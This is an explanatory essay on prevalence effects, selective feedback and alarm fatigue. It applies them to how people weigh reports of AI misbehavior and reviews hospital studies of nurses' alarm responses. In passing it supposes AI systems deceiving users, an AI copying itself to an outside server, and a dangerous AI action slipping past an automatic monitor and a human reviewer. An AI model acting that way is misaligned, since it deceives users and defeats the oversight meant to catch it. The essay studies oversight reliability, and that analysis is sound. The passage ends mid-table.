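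This widening of a category when its instances become rarer is called prevalence-induced concept change. It still happened when the experimenters told students that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked students to judge the same color the same way throughout. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent students seems to have reduced the effect but did not remove it. The effect also appeared with more complicated judgments. Students began to see neutral faces as threats when threatening faces became rare, and people playing the part of an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals when clearly unethical ones became rare.

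Reports of AI misbehavior have multiplied, so the closer match is the opposite case, in which the thing people are looking for becomes more common. Levari and colleagues tested this once, with 22 students, only about half of whom saw the share of blue dots rise from 6 to 50 percent. Those students became less likely to call the in-between dots blue. By analogy, a reader who has seen many systems lie outright might stop counting a slightly misleading answer as deception. But the experiment is thin evidence for a claim about public attitudes, because it was small and nobody in the study judged faces or proposals while the bad ones became more common.

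The experiment also changed the *share* of blue dots, which is different from their number. If developers publish many more trivial incidents along with a few more serious ones, the number of serious incidents rises while their share falls. Readers who compare each report with the other reports should then widen their idea of a serious incident, but those who compare it with all news about AI might narrow theirs if misbehavior now makes up more of that news. We can't clearly predict the effect without specifying which comparison people make.

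Such a shift isn't always a mistake. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper may reasonably count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start counting jaywalking as assault. They didn't calculate d′ or c, because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue.

### How feedback changes the direction

The widening is puzzling because people in the search experiments became stricter when targets were rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the difference to feedback. They analyzed the results of 51 people who did the dot task twice, once with feedback after every dot and once without. The share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 percent each time. People became stricter about calling a dot blue when they got feedback and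 more lenient when they didn't. The researchers calculated d′ by treating the midpoint of the color range as the true boundary, and it hardly changed in either case.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, a person knows only her own answers. She notices that she is saying "blue" less often, suspects she has become too strict, and compensates. With feedback, she also sees her errors. Suppose she identifies 84 percent of the blue dots and mistakes 16 percent of the others for blue. When half the dots are blue, she makes eight misses and eight false alarms per hundred dots. When a tenth are blue, she makes fewer than two misses and more than fourteen false alarms. Nearly all her mistakes are now false alarms, so she becomes stricter.

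A standard that people learn with feedback can also persist. In a second experiment, people judged shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Those who started with feedback did not widen the category after the feedback stopped.

Taking feedback away doesn't always make people more lenient. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalyzed experiments in which people watched road videos for a third of a second and said whether there was a hazard that called for an immediate response. Hazards appeared in 50 percent of the videos in one session and 4 percent in another. A separate group of 48 drivers had rated how dangerous each video looked, from 0 to 1, which let Song and Wolfe estimate how dangerous a video had to look for people to report a hazard half the time. When hazards were rare, people became stricter with or without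 feedback, but the threshold rose by 0.30 with full feedback and only 0.13 with none. With full feedback, the miss rate for even the most dangerous hazards at least doubled when hazards were rare. Song and Wolfe suggest that road scenes may vary too much for the category to widen as it did with dots.

In another version, people received feedback only when they had missed a hazard, and their threshold still rose by 0.23. Of these experiments, this one most resembles the situation of someone who dismisses a report about AI, since she would expect to hear about it again only if she were badly wrong. People presumably took silence after a "no" as confirmation, much as Caruso and colleagues suggest people take explicit feedback in visual search. A reader who dismisses fifty reports and hears of no disaster may take the silence as fifty confirmations, even though the outcomes of some of those incidents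 are still unknown.

### Checking only the cases acted on

Feedback can also mislead because it covers only some of the cases. In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth modeled how people stay confident in poor judgment, and they restated the argument in a review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). An employer sees how her hires perform but rarely learns how the applicants she rejected would have done. If most applicants are capable, most of her hires will do well even if she chose them badly, and she will credit her own judgment. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on hiring, adds that managers probably assume their rejections were correct, which gives them many apparent successes.

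Suppose a reviewer at an AI company reads 1,000 incident reports and investigates 28, of which five turn out to be serious. If ten of the 1,000 were serious, she caught half of them and her d′ is about 2. If fifty were serious, she caught one in ten and her d′ is about 0.7. She can't tell which is true from her investigations, because the serious reports she missed are among the 972 she didn't investigate. She knows of 23 false alarms and no misses, so judging by the errors she can see, she should be stricter about which reports she investigates.

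It is less clear how strongly this affects people in practice. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, gave some participants feedback only after a positive decision. In general, these participants made fewer positive decisions than people with full feedback, as the argument predicts. But when only 20 percent of cases were positive, the lowest rate in the experiment, they eventually made about as many and only took longer to reach that level. Selective feedback may therefore shift the criterion less when signals are rare, although the events at issue here are far rarer than 20 percent of cases.

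The comparison with job applications is imperfect because a catastrophe that followed an ignored report about an AI system would be hard to miss. Less conspicuous errors can stay hidden, such as when a system goes on deceiving its users after someone has dismissed the first sign. Acting on a report can also hide the outcome. If engineers retrain a system after a warning, they may never learn whether the original version would have done any harm, and critics can call the warning a false alarm when no one can prove them wrong.

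### Rare outcomes in small samples

People can also overlook a rare outcome because they have seen too few cases. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read a description of each option. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked before choosing, and each press showed a sample outcome. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, but 72 percent of the students who had sampled outcomes took it, compared with 36 percent of those who had read the description.

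The students typically sampled only about 15 times across both buttons. In another problem, where one button had a 10 percent chance of winning 32 points, 18 of 25 students never saw the win. Small samples tend to understate rare events. If 1,000 people each drew 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent outcome, about 390 would see that outcome less than the expected two times, and about 320 would see it more than twice.

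The effect also appears without sampling. In an experiment by Barron and Erev (2003), which Hertwig and colleagues describe, people chose repeatedly and saw the result of each choice. They preferred an 80 percent chance of $4 to a certain $3 in 63 percent of choices, compared with 20 percent in an older study that described the same options to people. Those who learned from experience seemed to give too little weight to the chance of getting nothing.

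Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that sampling error could explain this. Someone who has never seen the rare outcome may weigh her evidence perfectly well and simply have an unrepresentative sample. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The distinction affects the remedy, because better information would be enough for a person with a poor sample, but someone who underweights what she has seen might need help using it.

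Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the same gap may lead doctors and parents to disagree about a vaccine. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the injection, while few doctors have seen such a case. An engineer who has worked with AI systems every day without seeing harm and an outsider who has read an estimate of catastrophic risk could disagree in the same way, even if they accept the same figures.

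### Fifty harmless incidents

Harmless incidents justify some reassurance, and we can calculate how much. Suppose 50 incidents have occurred, each with the same independent chance p of leading to catastrophe, and none did. The probability of that record is (1 − p)^50, which equals 5 percent when p is 5.8 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the chance per incident is still about 6 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of incidents gives approximately the same bound. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 harmless incidents, and lowering it to 0.01 percent would take about 30,000.

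The bound marks only what the record can rule out, and someone may have good reasons to think that the risk was much lower from the start. Take two hypotheses, that the chance per incident is 1 percent or 0.01 percent, and suppose a reader considers them equally likely. If the chance is 1 percent, 50 harmless incidents in a row have a probability of 60.5 percent. If it is 0.01 percent, they have a probability of 99.5 percent. The reader's probability for the more dangerous hypothesis should therefore fall to

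0.605 / (0.605 + 0.995) = 0.38

or 38 percent. The average chance of catastrophe that she assigns to the next incident falls from about 0.5 to 0.38 percent. She should be a little less worried than before, but only a little. About 300 harmless incidents would bring the dangerous hypothesis down to 5 percent.

All of this assumes that every incident carried the same risk. Suppose instead that misbehavior can lead to catastrophe only once systems pass some level of capability, perhaps because weaker ones can't get past ordinary security. Someone who believes this and someone who thinks AI will never be dangerous would both expect incidents from weaker systems to be harmless, so those incidents don't favor either view. If 40 of the 50 incidents came from systems below that level, and the risk per incident above it is either 1 percent or 0.01 percent, only the other ten help distinguish the two.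 They lower the probability of the 1 percent risk from 50 to about 47.5 percent.

A skeptic could fairly object that no evidence can count against the hypothesis if a believer can raise the supposed danger level each time a stronger system turns out to be harmless. Believers can answer this objection by specifying the level in advance, for instance as a system's ability to copy itself to an outside server without help. Harmless incidents above that level then count against the hypothesis. If a believer keeps raising the level, their predictions have repeatedly failed, and others should trust the next one less.

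### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Another reason to discount a clean record may be that nobody would be around to see a bad one. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this argument about asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters. If each of 1,000 planets like Earth had a 50 percent chance of a giant eruption, about 500 would have one. If their people had a 10 percent chance of surviving it, people would remain on about 50 of those planets, as well as on the 500 that had no eruption. Only 9 percent of the 550 planets that still had people would have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took their own history as a fair sample would estimate the risk at 9 percent instead of 50, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

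In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history when the event would certainly kill everyone. Applied to AI, this implies that if a catastrophe would leave no survivors, anyone counting incidents will find only harmless ones, whatever the risk was. The probability of the dangerous hypothesis would then stay at 50 percent instead of falling to 38 percent.

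Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this effect biases estimates from the historical record. One reason to agree is that survival is itself evidence. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad and every shot misses. She could never have observed her own death, but she would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, because her survival is much more likely if they did. Similarly, people are more likely to be alive after 50 incidents if each carried a small risk than if each carried a large one.

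The disagreement is about whether survival should count as evidence or be taken as given. For recent AI incidents, it seems right to count it, because the people following them were alive before the incidents began and could have said in advance how likely they were to survive on each hypothesis. The case is harder for disasters in the distant past, before anyone existed to make such a prediction. With 50 incidents, the choice matters fairly little, since the result is 38 percent if survival counts and 50 percent if it is taken as given. After 300, the results would be 5 percent and 50 percent. The choice also matters much less for catastrophes that most people would survive. If Q were 90 percent in the eruption example, the factor would be 1.06.

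### Substitutes for outcomes

Ćirković and colleagues' remedy is to look for evidence that does not depend on our having survived. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit now instead of relying on old craters. The equivalent for AI is to study the parts of a possible catastrophe, many of which can be observed even if the whole catastrophe has never occurred.

Near misses are the most natural substitute for feedback about outcomes. Song and Wolfe note that drivers give themselves feedback with thoughts such as "That was close", and near misses, unlike crashes, are common enough to learn from. But people can take the same near miss as a warning or as proof that the safeguards work.

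Deliberate tests give clearer answers. Lyu and colleagues discuss adding a few cases with known answers to an expert's ordinary work to give the expert immediate feedback on those cases. A company could similarly add invented reports of serious misbehavior to those its reviewer reads, which would reveal some of the misses that selective feedback hides. But the invented reports can only describe kinds of misbehavior that someone has already thought of, and Lyu and colleagues caution that nobody knows how such occasional feedback affects people.

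Engineers can estimate much smaller probabilities of harm by measuring each component's failure rate separately. Suppose harm requires a system to attempt a dangerous action, an automatic monitor to miss it, and a human reviewer to miss it too. If tests put these chances at 1 in 100, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10, harm should follow about once in 20,000 tasks. Engineers could estimate each rate from a few thousand trials, but they would need about 60,000 tasks without harm to support the same figure from the overall record. Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured on cases where the earlier failures have already happened. If the reviewer misses half of the actions that the monitor misses, harm should follow about once in 4,000 tasks.

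Even a good estimate of the risk leaves the cost of a miss, which someone has to state openly. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and a reader's d′ is 2. The formula for the best criterion then gives these policies:

| Chance that an incident leads to catastrophe | Serious reports to act on | Trivial reports to act on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 98% | 56% |
| 0.5% (even odds, before the 50 incidents) | 97% | 43% |
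| 0.38% (after the 50 incidents) | 95% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 44% | 1.6% |

For a reader who began at even odds, 50 harmless incidents justify only the small change between the middle two rows. If she now ignores more than half of the serious reports, she is acting as if she were already sure the risk is 0.01 percent, or as if she thought a miss was much less harmful. If a miss were only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, her best policy after the 50 incidents would be to act on about 70 percent of the serious reports and 7 percent of the trivial ones.

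## Hospital studies of how fast nurses answer alarms

In a hospital, researchers can review each alarm, decide whether the patient needed help, and time how long the nurse took to come, but few have done so. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found 24 observational studies of monitor alarms published up to April 2015. Nine dealt with response times, but only two tested whether nurses respond more slowly when a patient sets off more alarms.

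In one of the two studies, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues timed responses to low-oxygen alarms on an adult surgical ward. Nurses took about 58 seconds to reach the quarter of patients with the most alarms, and about 45 seconds to reach the quarter with the fewest. But response times were not associated with the number of *false* alarms nurses had been exposed to, which should have mattered most if the cry-wolf effect caused the delay. The nurses may instead have been slower because they had more trips to make.

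### Two hours of alarms

The other was the 2015 study by Bonafide and colleagues, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They placed up to six small cameras in each room and filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours. Half of the children were on a general ward, and half were in intensive care with heart or lung failure. The equipment sounded 5,070 alarms. The researchers did not analyze data from one child in intensive care who set off 1,430 of them in five hours.

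In intensive care, 75.6 percent of the alarms about a patient's condition were valid and 12.9 percent were actionable. On the ward, 38.9 percent were valid and 1.0 percent were actionable. None of the ward's heart-rate alarms needed action, although 87 percent of them were valid.

Bonafide and colleagues measured response time from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window. They timed only alarms that could signal a threat to life and that sounded while no clinician was in the room. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. For each alarm that came at least two hours into the filming, they also counted the nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours. All times in the table are in minutes.

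| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Median response | Time by which nurses had answered 75% | Modeled response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
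| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modeled times come from a curve the researchers fitted to all the responses, and they rise steadily in both units. The raw times on the ward are less regular. The median response was slightly faster after 80 or more nonactionable alarms than after fewer than 30. The slowest responses differed much more. In the most exposed group, a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the least exposed group.

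The long waits for the 58 ward alarms in the top group may come from only a few long absences. If a child's monitor sounds ten times while the nurse is away for an hour, a single visit ends all ten waits, and the study counts ten slow responses. In both units, the middle and top groups did not differ significantly from each other, although both were significantly slower than the least exposed group.

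### Other reasons for a slow response

The researchers counted earlier alarms from the same child, so the nurses may have learned that this child's alarms were harmless. Suppose one in ten children on a ward is getting worse, a tenth of those children's alarms need action, and the other children's alarms never do. If all the children set off alarms equally often, the first alarm from a child the nurse doesn't know has a 1 in 100 chance of needing action. After 30 harmless alarms from that child, the chance is about 1 in 2,100. By the formula for the best criterion, a nurse with a d′ of 2 should then move her cutoff for that child about one and a half standard deviations toward not responding, and keep her cutoff for other children the same.

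A nurse who was tired of alarms in general would be slower to reach both children. Comparing her response times for the two would be a good test, but the 2015 study doesn't relate a nurse's response to one child to the alarms she had heard from another. The calculation also assumes that a stable child stays stable. On a real ward some don't, so what a nurse has learned about a child can become outdated.

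Workload is another possible explanation. A child who sets off many alarms may need more care, and the nurse may also be busy with her other patients. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for this. Slow responses could even be the cause of the extra alarms. A loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until somebody reattaches it, so if a nurse is busy elsewhere for much of the morning, the alarms will accumulate, and she will probably be slow to respond to the later ones too.

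The study also couldn't show whether the nurses had become stricter or had lost sensitivity. The ward had only about 14 actionable alarms, too few for a reliable hit rate, and some may have sounded while a nurse was already in the room. Nearly all the ward's response times therefore measure how long a nurse took to reach a child who needed nothing. Those delays do harm only if nurses are also slower to reach the few children who need help.

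### The alarms that mattered

Bonafide and colleagues collected more data for their next study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time* (2017). They filmed 551 hours of 38 nurses caring for 100 children at the same hospital. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable. The median response time, adjusted for other factors, was 10.4 minutes, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, which had predicted slower responses in 2015, no longer did.

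HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that the nurses answered the 50 actionable alarms in about a minute on average, and that no delay endangered any of the children. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses' "intuition was correct."

Nurses who could no longer tell serious alarms from trivial ones would have taken about ten minutes to answer either kind. The difference in the nurses' actual response times allows a rough estimate of their sensitivity, if a response within two minutes counts as a yes and waiting times follow an exponential curve, the simplest standard model. The nurses would then answer 86 percent of the actionable alarms in time, given an average wait of one minute, and about 12 percent of the others, given a median wait of 10.4 minutes, which yields a d′ of a little over 2. The exact value depends on the assumed curve, but a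 tenfold difference in speed is hard to produce without good discrimination.

Some of that difference may come from how the researchers classified the alarms. If they used the same definition as in 2015, an alarm could count as actionable because a nurse arrived quickly, found the child's oxygen still low and turned up the supply. If the nurse had come ten minutes later, the child might already have recovered, and the alarm might have counted as nonactionable. The definition also counts alarms as actionable if they should have led to action but staff missed or misread them, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

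Fifty alarms is also a small sample. Even if the nurses answered every one promptly, the true miss rate could be as high as 6 percent, by the same calculation as for 50 harmless AI incidents. The study is good evidence that the nurses could still recognize serious alarms, but it measured them only once, so it can't show whether they had once been better at it.

Several things predicted how fast a nurse came:

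| | Faster response | Slower response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Any other: 10.4 minutes |
| Earlier alarms from the child | Some had needed intervention: 5.5 | None had: 10.7 |
| Child's medical team | Complex care service: 5.3 | Other: 11.1 |
| Nurse's patients | One: 3.5 | More than one: 10.6 |
| Nurse's experience | Less than a year: 4.4 | A year or more: 8.8 |
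| Family in the room | No: 6.3 | Yes: 11.7 |

The first three rows list factors that make an alarm more likely to be serious, so a nurse with good judgment should respond faster when they are present. The number of patients mainly affects whether she is free to come. She may respond more slowly when family is in the room because a parent can call for help, which makes waiting safer.

Livernois's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times also rose by 15 percent with each hour of the shift. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes this as getting "a little bit slower" each hour, but 15 percent an hour would triple the response time over eight hours. The researchers treat the slowdown as a sign of physical and mental fatigue. It resembles a vigilance decrement, although the nurses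 may also have had more to do later in the day.

Experience is the hardest factor to interpret. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that years of nonactionable alarms may matter more than those from the last two hours. Experienced nurses' slower responses would fit this "chronic alarm fatigue", but could also mean that they had learned which alarms they could safely leave. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how fast the experienced nurses answered actionable alarms. If they were as quick as newcomers on those, their slower average would be a sign of skill. HealthDay calls chronic alarm fatigue a "key determinant" in its headline, which is stronger than the researchers' "may be".

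### Severe alarms in Swedish emergency departments

A much larger dataset also suggests that staff keep responding to severe alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms from two months of records at three Swedish emergency departments. Most were technical, such as those for a loose electrode. In the two larger departments, an alarm went off about every 30 seconds.

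Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, such as one for a stopped heart, and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Both times rose when the department had more alarms. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the median for high-severity alarms, while only 4.8 extra alarms an hour added a second for low-severity ones. At those rates, 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second to the high-severity median and about 21 seconds to the low-severity one.

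The contrast is weaker in proportion, since the extra time is about 7 percent of the usual 11 seconds and about 16 percent of the usual 132. Part of the difference may also come from the monitors. Staff have to confirm a high-severity alarm by hand at the bedside, but a low-severity alarm goes silent by itself if the patient's readings return to normal, and staff can then confirm it later.

Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were false, so they couldn't calculate d′ either. Severity on the monitor is only a stand-in for whether the patient needed help. Still, if staff had stopped distinguishing between alarms, the noise should have slowed their responses to severe ones by more than a second.

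The researchers also interviewed 20 staff. One nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf and said that after enough of them "you think it is nothing". Others believed that their colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms. A physician said that when the nurse is away, the assistant nurse and the physician may each think the alarm is somebody else's job. None of the departments had assigned anyone to watch the central monitors. An alarm can go unanswered for this reason even if everyone who hears it knows it is serious, so neither a stricter criterion nor lost sensitivity would explain the miss.

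### Ten infants and what their nurses knew

A low response rate can be less worrying than it looks if the alarms are short. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied ten premature infants in private rooms at a Dutch intensive care unit. Over 99 days, the infants set off 5,967 critical alarms, the most urgent kind. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds only 26 percent of the time.

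But the median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, and the median alarm for a slow heartbeat lasted 6. The nurses who arrived within 90 seconds took a median of 55 seconds, so most alarms would have stopped before anyone could reach the room. Each additional 20 seconds that an alarm lasted raised the odds of a response by 15 percent. Waiting still carries risk. Joshi and colleagues cite research that links low-oxygen episodes of more than a minute in extremely premature infants to later death or disability.

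Nurses' responses also depended on the type of alarm. The odds of a response were 1.47 times as high for a slow heartbeat as for low oxygen, and 0.35 times as high for a ventilator alarm. A nurse who answered 26 percent of low-oxygen alarms would therefore answer about 34 percent of slow-heartbeat alarms and 11 percent of ventilator alarms. Nurses responded less to infants with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen often dips, and more to infants with a blood infection, bleeding in the brain or a dangerous bowel disease. Differences between infants accounted for 30 percent of the variation in responses.

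The nurses still cared about the alarms. Of the 56 who completed a questionnaire, most regarded critical alarms as clinically relevant, although only 23 percent said they went to the room immediately. The nurses looked at their handheld devices first and then often checked the infant's heart or breathing trace on a screen elsewhere. The study measured responses with a camera above the bed, so a nurse who checked the trace but stayed where she was counted as not having responded.

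Joshi and colleagues also defined a clinically relevant alarm as one that brought a nurse within 90 seconds. By that definition a nurse can never miss a relevant alarm, so the study can describe how nurses choose which alarms to answer but not whether they choose well. The Philadelphia studies are better evidence on whether they do, because reviewers judged what each child needed.

Both teams found that nurses rely heavily on what they already know about a patient. This can make them much better at picking out serious alarms than the alarms alone would allow. Suppose a nurse has a d′ of only 1 when she judges an alarm by its sound and duration. She hears 100 alarms from unstable children, nine of which need action, and 900 from stable children, one of which does. She is lenient with the unstable children's alarms, responding to 84 percent of the serious ones and 50 percent of the trivial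 ones. She is stricter with the stable children's, responding to 16 percent of the serious ones and 2.3 percent of the trivial ones. Overall, she responds to 77 percent of serious alarms and about 7 percent of trivial ones, which gives a d′ of more than 2.

She does better because she responds more readily to alarms from the children most likely to need her, not because she has become better at judging the sound. If she moved to a ward where she knew none of the patients, her d′ would fall back to 1, but alarm fatigue would not be the cause. Similarly, people who read about an AI system's misbehavior seldom know how the system had behaved before or what safeguards surrounded it.

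### Deaths and incident reports

Nurses sometimes miss serious alarms, and patients have died as a result. The most often cited figures come from the Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these, 80 ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and 5 in extra care or a longer stay.

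Many of these events had causes other than alarm fatigue. Staff had inappropriately turned off an alarm in 36 cases. In 30 the alarm system was missing or inadequate, in 25 staff couldn't hear the alarm everywhere they needed to, and in 21 the settings were wrong. One event could have several causes. Alarm fatigue might explain why staff turned an alarm off, but it can't explain why an alarm was missing or couldn't be heard. The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but in a separate list that gives no numbers.

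The 80 deaths in 98 reports cannot show what share of alarm failures are fatal, because hospitals report most such events voluntarily and are more likely to report a death than a delay that did no harm. The Joint Commission warns against using the reports to estimate how often events occur or whether they are increasing. Pennsylvania has a statewide system that also collects near misses. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Alarm Interventions during Medical Telemetry Monitoring* (2008) describes 277 reports about responses to the alarms of patients on heart monitors, of which only three involved a death.

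Counts of deaths depend just as much on the method. For *Physiologic Alarm Management* (2011), Lacker and other analysts searched the Pennsylvania reports for words such as "alarm" and "telemetry" and found 187 that mentioned a death between June 2004 and December 2010. In 35 of these, the death was related to how staff or equipment handled an alarm. HealthExec's *Provider error accounts for most monitor-related deaths in Pa* attributes 31 of the 35 to human error, while the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Alarm Fatigue Plagues Hospitals* (2011) attributes only nine to events that involved alarm fatigue. If both figures are right, at least 22 of the human errors did not involve alarm fatigue.

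The Joint Commission cites a Food and Drug Administration database that lists 566 alarm-related deaths in the United States between January 2005 and June 2010. For the same period, ECRI, a patient safety organization, cites 216 manufacturer reports of such deaths.

Later papers have more often repeated these figures than improved on them, and some have made stronger claims about them. *Alarm fatigue and sleep quality in medical staff* (2024) attributes the 566 deaths to alarm mismanagement. *Translation and psychometric evaluation of the Chinese version* of an alarm fatigue questionnaire (2026) attributes them to alarm fatigue itself, a cause not given in the original count. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) adds that the true number of harmful events may be up to ten times the number reported.

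Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, still rely on the 98 events and the 566 deaths. They add an analysis in which human error accounted for about 47 percent of incidents with heart monitors, but its examples include dead batteries and badly connected leads. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) describes individual deaths. In one, staff turned off the alarms after an operation and didn't turn them back on, so nobody noticed that the patient was struggling to breathe. The staff may have been tired of the noise or forgotten about the alarms.

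These reports can't show how often nurses miss serious alarms, because nobody files a report when a nurse answers one in time. The deaths are compatible with the fast responses in Philadelphia. If nurses miss one actionable alarm in a thousand, a study that includes 50 such alarms has a 95 percent chance of recording no misses, but a hospital with 10,000 of them a year would still have about ten misses a year.

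The cause of a miss is just as hard to determine afterward. The Joint Commission describes a 60-year-old man who died in 2010 after a falling branch injured his head. In intensive care, his rising heart rate and falling oxygen level both set off alarms. Staff responded only after about an hour, when a critical alarm signaled that he had stopped breathing. They may have heard the earlier alarms and judged them too weak to act on, which would be a strict criterion. They may have been unable to distinguish those alarms from trivial ones, or each may have assumed that a colleague was responding. To find out, an investigator would have to learn who heard the first alarms and how they interpreted them.

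## True alarms that need no action, in hospitals and in AI

Hospital researchers often use "false alarm" to include true alarms that need no action, such as those for a brief dip in oxygen. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that 86 to 99.5 percent of monitor alarms are false. A systematic review, *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, gives nearly the same range, 85 to 99 percent, for alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant". Both can be right only if few alarms are true but insignificant. Such alarms were common on the children's ward in Philadelphia, where 38.9 percent of alarms were valid but only 1 percent were actionable.

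*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an older count in which staff in a children's intensive care unit sorted a week's 2,176 alarms into three groups. They called 68 percent false, 26 percent induced by their own handling of the patient or equipment, and 5 percent significant, meaning that the alarm led to a change in treatment. None of these groups fits a real dip in a vital sign that passed by itself, so staff may have counted such alarms as false.

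### A month of alarms in San Francisco

Some kinds of alarm are accurately described as "false." *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm recorded in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent on-screen messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

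Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six kinds that warn of abnormal heart rhythms. They checked each alarm against all seven of the patient's heart traces and, where available, the blood pressure. For example, an alarm was false if the monitor indicated that the heart had stopped while the blood pressure kept pulsing. They judged 88.8 percent of the alarms false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the traces, produced 45 percent of the alarms. Without that patient, the false share would still be at least about 80 percent.

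Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. The monitors correctly detected 502 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. One patient had 334 of these episodes, and an implanted device ended them all. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. Those 12 occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

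When an episode begins, a nurse can't know whether it will last. Even if she is sure the alarm is true, the chance that the episode will reach 30 seconds is 12 in 168, or 7 percent. But only 25 episodes reached ten seconds, so after ten seconds the chance is 12 in 25, or 48 percent. Waiting gives her much better evidence, but it delays help by ten seconds for the patients in the most danger.

Other true alarms that needed no action came from conditions staff already knew about. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have switched the rhythm alarm to a silent message and raised the heart-rate limit from 130 to 150.

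### Interventions expected and interventions made

Klopfenstein and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 23 percent of intensive care alarms were actionable. The international standard, IEC 60601-1-8, defines an actionable alarm by the intervention staff would be expected to make, but they labeled a Berlin hospital's past alarms by whether staff actually intervened within a set time. Their labeling rules cover only changes to breathing support and medication.

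This produces some odd labels. If a nurse turns a patient on his side and his oxygen level recovers, the alarm counts as nonactionable, because the hospital's records of positioning are too poor to use. If staff change a medication as already planned, an alarm just before the change could look actionable. Such labels may still be good enough to train software that filters alarms, but nurses' scores based on them would partly reflect the quality of the hospital's records.

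### One nurse, two scores

In signal detection theory, whether a response is correct depends on how the signal is defined. When a nurse ignores a brief, real dip in oxygen that needs no action, her response is a miss if the signal is an abnormal reading, but a correct rejection if the signal is a patient who needs action.

The choice can greatly change her score. In the proportions of the Philadelphia ward, 1,000 alarms would include 10 that are actionable, 379 that are valid but nonactionable, and 611 that are invalid. A nurse who judges whether the patient needs her might respond to 90 percent of the actionable alarms and 10 percent of the rest. A nurse who judges only whether the reading is real might respond to 90 percent of the valid alarms and 10 percent of the invalid ones.

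| | Nurse who judges need | Nurse who judges whether the reading is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trips per 1,000 alarms | 108 | 411 |
| **If the signal is a patient who needs action** | | |
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | 90% and 10% | 90% and 41% |
| d′ and c | 2.6 and 0 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| **If the signal is an abnormal reading** | | |
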